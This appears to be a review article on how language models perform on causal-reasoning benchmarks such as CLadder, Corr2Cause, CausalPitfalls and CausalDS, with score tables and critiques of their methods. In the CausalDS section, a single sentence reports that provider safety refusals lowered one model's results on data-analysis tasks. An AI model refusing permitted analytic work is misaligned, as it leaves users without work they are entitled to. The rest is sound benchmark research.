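Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to the plain prompt by cause. The model misread the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, answered by intuition instead of calculating in 23, and copied the wrong probabilities in 8. In a sample of failures where the DoWhy library did the calculating, they counted 37 calls to the wrong function, 10 wrong causal graphs and 13 programs that didn't run properly. The wrong calls often happened because the model had mistaken the level of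 the question. Wrong calls and wrong graphs are both errors in formulating the problem, and together they made up almost four in five of the errors with DoWhy.

Calculation errors do still occur, and people make them too. One worked solution printed in the paper gives the right formula for a natural indirect effect but substitutes into it incorrectly, getting 0.0173 instead of −0.112.

### From correlations to a graph

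Corr2Cause, also by Jin and colleagues, tests formulation without arithmetic. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a proposed causal relation follows. The dataset has more than 200,000 examples, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025).

Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank each correlate with a car not starting, but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, only one causal graph fits, with an arrow from each to the car not starting, so it follows that a flat battery causes the car not to start. Now suppose that A, B and C all correlate, but A and C are independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. "A causes B" is true in only the first, so it doesn't follow. The correct answer is yes only if the causal claim holds in every graph that fits.

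Most of the correct answers are no, so researchers usually report the F1 score for the yes answers. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) notes that some older models answered no to nearly every question and scored well under 5. Random answers score about 20, and GPT-4 scored 29. Fine-tuning raised one small model's score to 95, but the score fell to 55 when the questions were reworded.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* has the model build the graph first, using a standard procedure called the PC algorithm. There are four stages, each with its own prompt:

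1. Connect every pair of variables that correlate, then delete the link between any pair that some statement makes independent.
2. Find the colliders. If A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, and knowing C is not what makes them independent, the arrows run from A and B into C.
3. Add any other arrows that the existing ones force, because the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.
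4. Check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that remains.

A small program turns each answer into a list of links or arrows for the next prompt. The comparison prompt describes the same algorithm, but the model has to do all the steps at once.

| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 70B model | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 685B | 64.6 | 79.8 |
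| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

The staged version also used about three times as many tokens, so longer reasoning may explain part of the gain. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini found the links perfectly and the colliders almost perfectly, and made most of their mistakes in the last two stages. A short conventional program can carry out stages two to four without error, so a model that only read the statements and passed them to such a program would presumably do better than any of these.

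Scores on Corr2Cause depend heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38 in CausalEval and 65 here, where the prompt explained the algorithm.

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) leave the final judgment to a separate program instead of the model. The model proposes several causal graphs and then answers small questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The program keeps a probability for each graph, multiplies it by 0.9 if the graph agrees with the model's answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If two graphs start at 50% each, one answer that agrees with only the first moves them to 90% and 10%, and a second such answer moves them to about 99% and 1%. Roy and Parbhoo report that this method raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, a recent reasoning model, from 34 to 93.

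That result needs checking. The starting score of 34 is far below what the older o3-mini achieved with a single prompt. The small questions have no right answer when several graphs fit the same correlations, because the text doesn't determine whether C would change. With eight candidate graphs and a model that is right 99% of the time, the convergence theorem implies at least a 92% chance of finding the correct graph after one yes-or-no answer, but one such answer can't single out one graph in eight. In Roy and Parbhoo's extended benchmark, with up to 24 variables, every correct answer is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%.

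### When a story contradicts stored knowledge

Building a graph first can also keep a model from relying on shortcuts. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, had language models write about 2,500 short stories from known causal chains. Some stories describe effects before their causes. In one, a wine tasting makes a charity fundraiser possible, and the reader learns only afterwards that an art exhibition had led to the wine tasting. The model has to say whether one event caused another, either directly or through other events.

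GPT-4o did very well when the story told causes before effects and much worse when it told effects first. Step-by-step prompting and worked examples didn't help. When GPT-4o only extracted the whole causal graph and a program followed the arrows to answer the questions, accuracy on the reversed stories rose by about half, to the level of the forward ones. But when GPT-4o had to answer the questions itself, using both the story and the graph it had just extracted, it relied on the order of the story again and the improvement disappeared completely.

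Stored knowledge interferes in a similar way. The study used causal chains from CauseNet and set apart the pairs of events that the model itself rated as atypical, such as streambank erosion leading to higher prices. A model wrote some of the stories based on these chains, and the others combine sentences from real web pages.

| Stories | Asked directly | Step by step | From the extracted graph |
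|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, fits stored knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, fits stored knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

This is the closest thing to a trade-off within a single model. The knowledge that makes GPT-4o almost perfect on ordinary stories lowers its score on unusual ones by more than 30 points. GPT-4o can still read the unusual stories correctly when the task doesn't call for stored knowledge.

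Part of the gap may also come from how the answer key defines a cause. It counts A as a cause of C whenever arrows lead from A to C, and so does the program that reads the extracted graph. But causal influence can fade or cancel along a chain, so a model asked directly might reasonably answer that streambank erosion doesn't raise prices, even if it affirms every link in between. The atypical pairs are probably farther apart on average, which would make such answers more common.

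Yamin and colleagues also didn't vary model size or training data, and they tested only models from 2024 that don't reason at length. Their results therefore don't show that broader training makes the conflict worse. Shrestha and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict matters less in larger models. Replacing familiar names with nonsense words lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on CLadder by 11 points at 8 billion parameters and by less than 3 at 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 2 points, and o3-mini's didn't fall.

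The same conflict can arise with data. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a table on a drink's health effects and changed only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but judged the drink beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm.

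### Writing code to analyze the data

The brand names come from the same project as CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 15 classic problems in causal inference, such as Simpson's paradox. It has 75 simulated datasets. Ten models each answered the questions once with raw data in the prompt and once by writing code and interpreting the code's output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

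According to a caption in the paper, code substantially improved results on every task and narrowed the gaps between the models. The detailed results contradict both claims. The ten models' average scores, out of 100, are as follows.

| Kind of problem | Raw data | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection | 20.7 | 28.8 |
| Applying results to other populations | 16.7 | 30.4 |
| Finding the causal structure | 15.2 | 15.7 |
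| Indirect effects | 37.8 | 33.4 |
| Interventions | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Counterfactuals | 10.6 | 9.4 |

The gap between the best and worst model grew from 27 points to 35. Code helped GPT-4.1 most, raising its average from 25.2 to 37.3, while Mistral 7B fell from 14.4 to 7.7. Small models often wrote programs that crashed. Du and colleagues found that giving these models one chance to fix the program could restore their scores to about what they were without code.

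The questions also vary in how much help they give. The easiest name the confounder and ask for adjusted rates, while the hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome. With code, GPT-4.1 scored 57.8 on the easiest and 19.7 on the hardest. We would expect this gap if formulation were the main difficulty, since the hints identify what to adjust for, which a Python interpreter doesn't do. But the rubric gives marks for things like pointing out the paradox, which only the easier questions ask for, so a correct but brief answer to a hard question would lose marks.

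### Formulation and calculation scored separately

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, collected 174 questions about 139 datasets from published political science papers and textbooks. They gave GPT-5.3 a Python environment, asked it to specify the research design and then estimate the effect, and marked the two parts separately.

The model named the right general strategy for 81% of the questions, but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. Even so, its estimates fell within the reference study's 95% interval in 83% of cases, and it found a significant effect in the opposite direction to a significant reference effect in only two cases.

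The 38% probably overstates how often the model misunderstood the problem, because many of the failures are about labels. In 28 of the 44 questions that compare cases just above and below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost, GPT-5.3 used the wrong technical name for the average effect. Another 24 failures come from textbook data on home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomized trial, whereas the reference answer adjusts for 25 characteristics of the families. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. But the original program was a randomized trial, and researchers later removed some of the families to create confounding, so the model may have been recalling the original.

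Other failures are substantive. GPT-5.3 left out necessary control variables in 42 cases and included harmful ones, such as consequences of the treatment, in 10. Its estimates were least accurate on questions that required an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. The median error on these questions was 50%, compared with 13.5% overall. One study, for example, estimates how having sisters affects men's views on women's rights, using the sex of the next-younger sibling as the instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 had the data but didn't identify the instrument.

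In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou and colleagues (2026) settled the formulation in advance by fixing the analysis plan, then varied the tools available to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the full set, a system called oci-agent, the model recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets and did far better than with a prompt alone. So when the plan is given, tools prevent most of the errors. Chou and colleagues also used a famous job-training study, but they warn that its experimental result, a $1,794 gain in earnings, is so widely published that a model could recite it without analyzing the data.

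### Agents tested on hidden causal models

Invented data avoid that risk. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a structural causal model, a story that describes its causal graph, and a table of data. The agent, a language model that can run commands and code in an isolated environment, receives only the story and the data.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, but an instrument alone doesn't determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion. That requires further assumptions, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. Without them, the correct response is to decline to give a number.

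The first version of the benchmark tested six agents, and the AI Accelerator Institute reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a score of 0.278. The current version runs twelve agents three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. Its overall score combines wrong decisions, numerical errors and errors in lists of variables or arrows, so lower is better. Decisions are answers that are either right or wrong, including whether to decline.

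| Agent | Realistic score | Decisions right | Hard score | Decisions right | Tokens per realistic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 96.1% | 0.73 | 90.4% | 5,100 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 72.8% | 0.56 | 73.0% | 235,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 78.7% | 0.96 | 64.5% | 160,300 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 73.5% | 0.64 | 83.9% | 247,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 0.63 | 85.4% | 25,000 |
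| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 81.4% | 1.14 | 65.2% | 21,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 81.0% | 1.42 | 69.0% | 31,200 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 59.2% | 1.59 | 47.4% | 32,700 |

Claude Opus 4.8's overall score ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 over three runs of the same exam, so small differences in this score mean little. Safety refusals by the provider also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam.

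Every agent recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The story describes the arrows, so this is much easier than the task in ReplaySCM, where models had to find the structure from data. The agents differed mainly in the next step, deciding whether the graph and the data determine the answer. The most common reasoning error was to claim that they do when they don't, usually because of an instrumental variable. Some models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

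Tool problems were the rarest kind of failure, but giving an agent software didn't make its numbers reliable. On the realistic exam, wrong decisions contributed only about 0.01 to GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.21, and numerical errors accounted for nearly all the rest. On the hard exam, which replaces many important variables with noisy measurements, GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions but came fourth overall because its error ranges were poor. Across the agents, three quarters of the ranges that missed the true effect were centered correctly but too narrow. The software had followed the agent's instructions, but the agent had underestimated the uncertainty. Leban and colleagues class such mistakes as data science errors rather than failures of causal reasoning or tool use. These errors were the most likely to recur when an agent started again.

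### Whether larger models gain less

CausalCoT helped GPT-4 and slightly hurt GPT-4o, so prescribed steps may stop helping as models learn to take such steps unprompted. The benefit of splitting a hard problem into stages declined less. On Corr2Cause, it raised the score by 17 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 15 for the full model, which has almost ten times as many parameters. Because the full model started closer to 100, its smaller gain closed more of the remaining gap, 43% compared with 33%.

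A programming environment can widen the gap between weaker and stronger models, because a model needs a certain amount of skill to benefit from one. In CausalPitfalls, code lowered Llama 3.1's average score by 5 points at 8 billion parameters and left it unchanged at 70 billion. The models that gained most were among the stronger ones.

Better models also get more out of the same tools. In CausalDS, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 had identical software, but GPT-6 Astra made 96% of the decisions in the realistic exam correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, and used a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, so the improvement could come from scale, training or both. The exam has no version without tools. Testing the newest models without tools on the questions that need no data would show how much they still gain from them.
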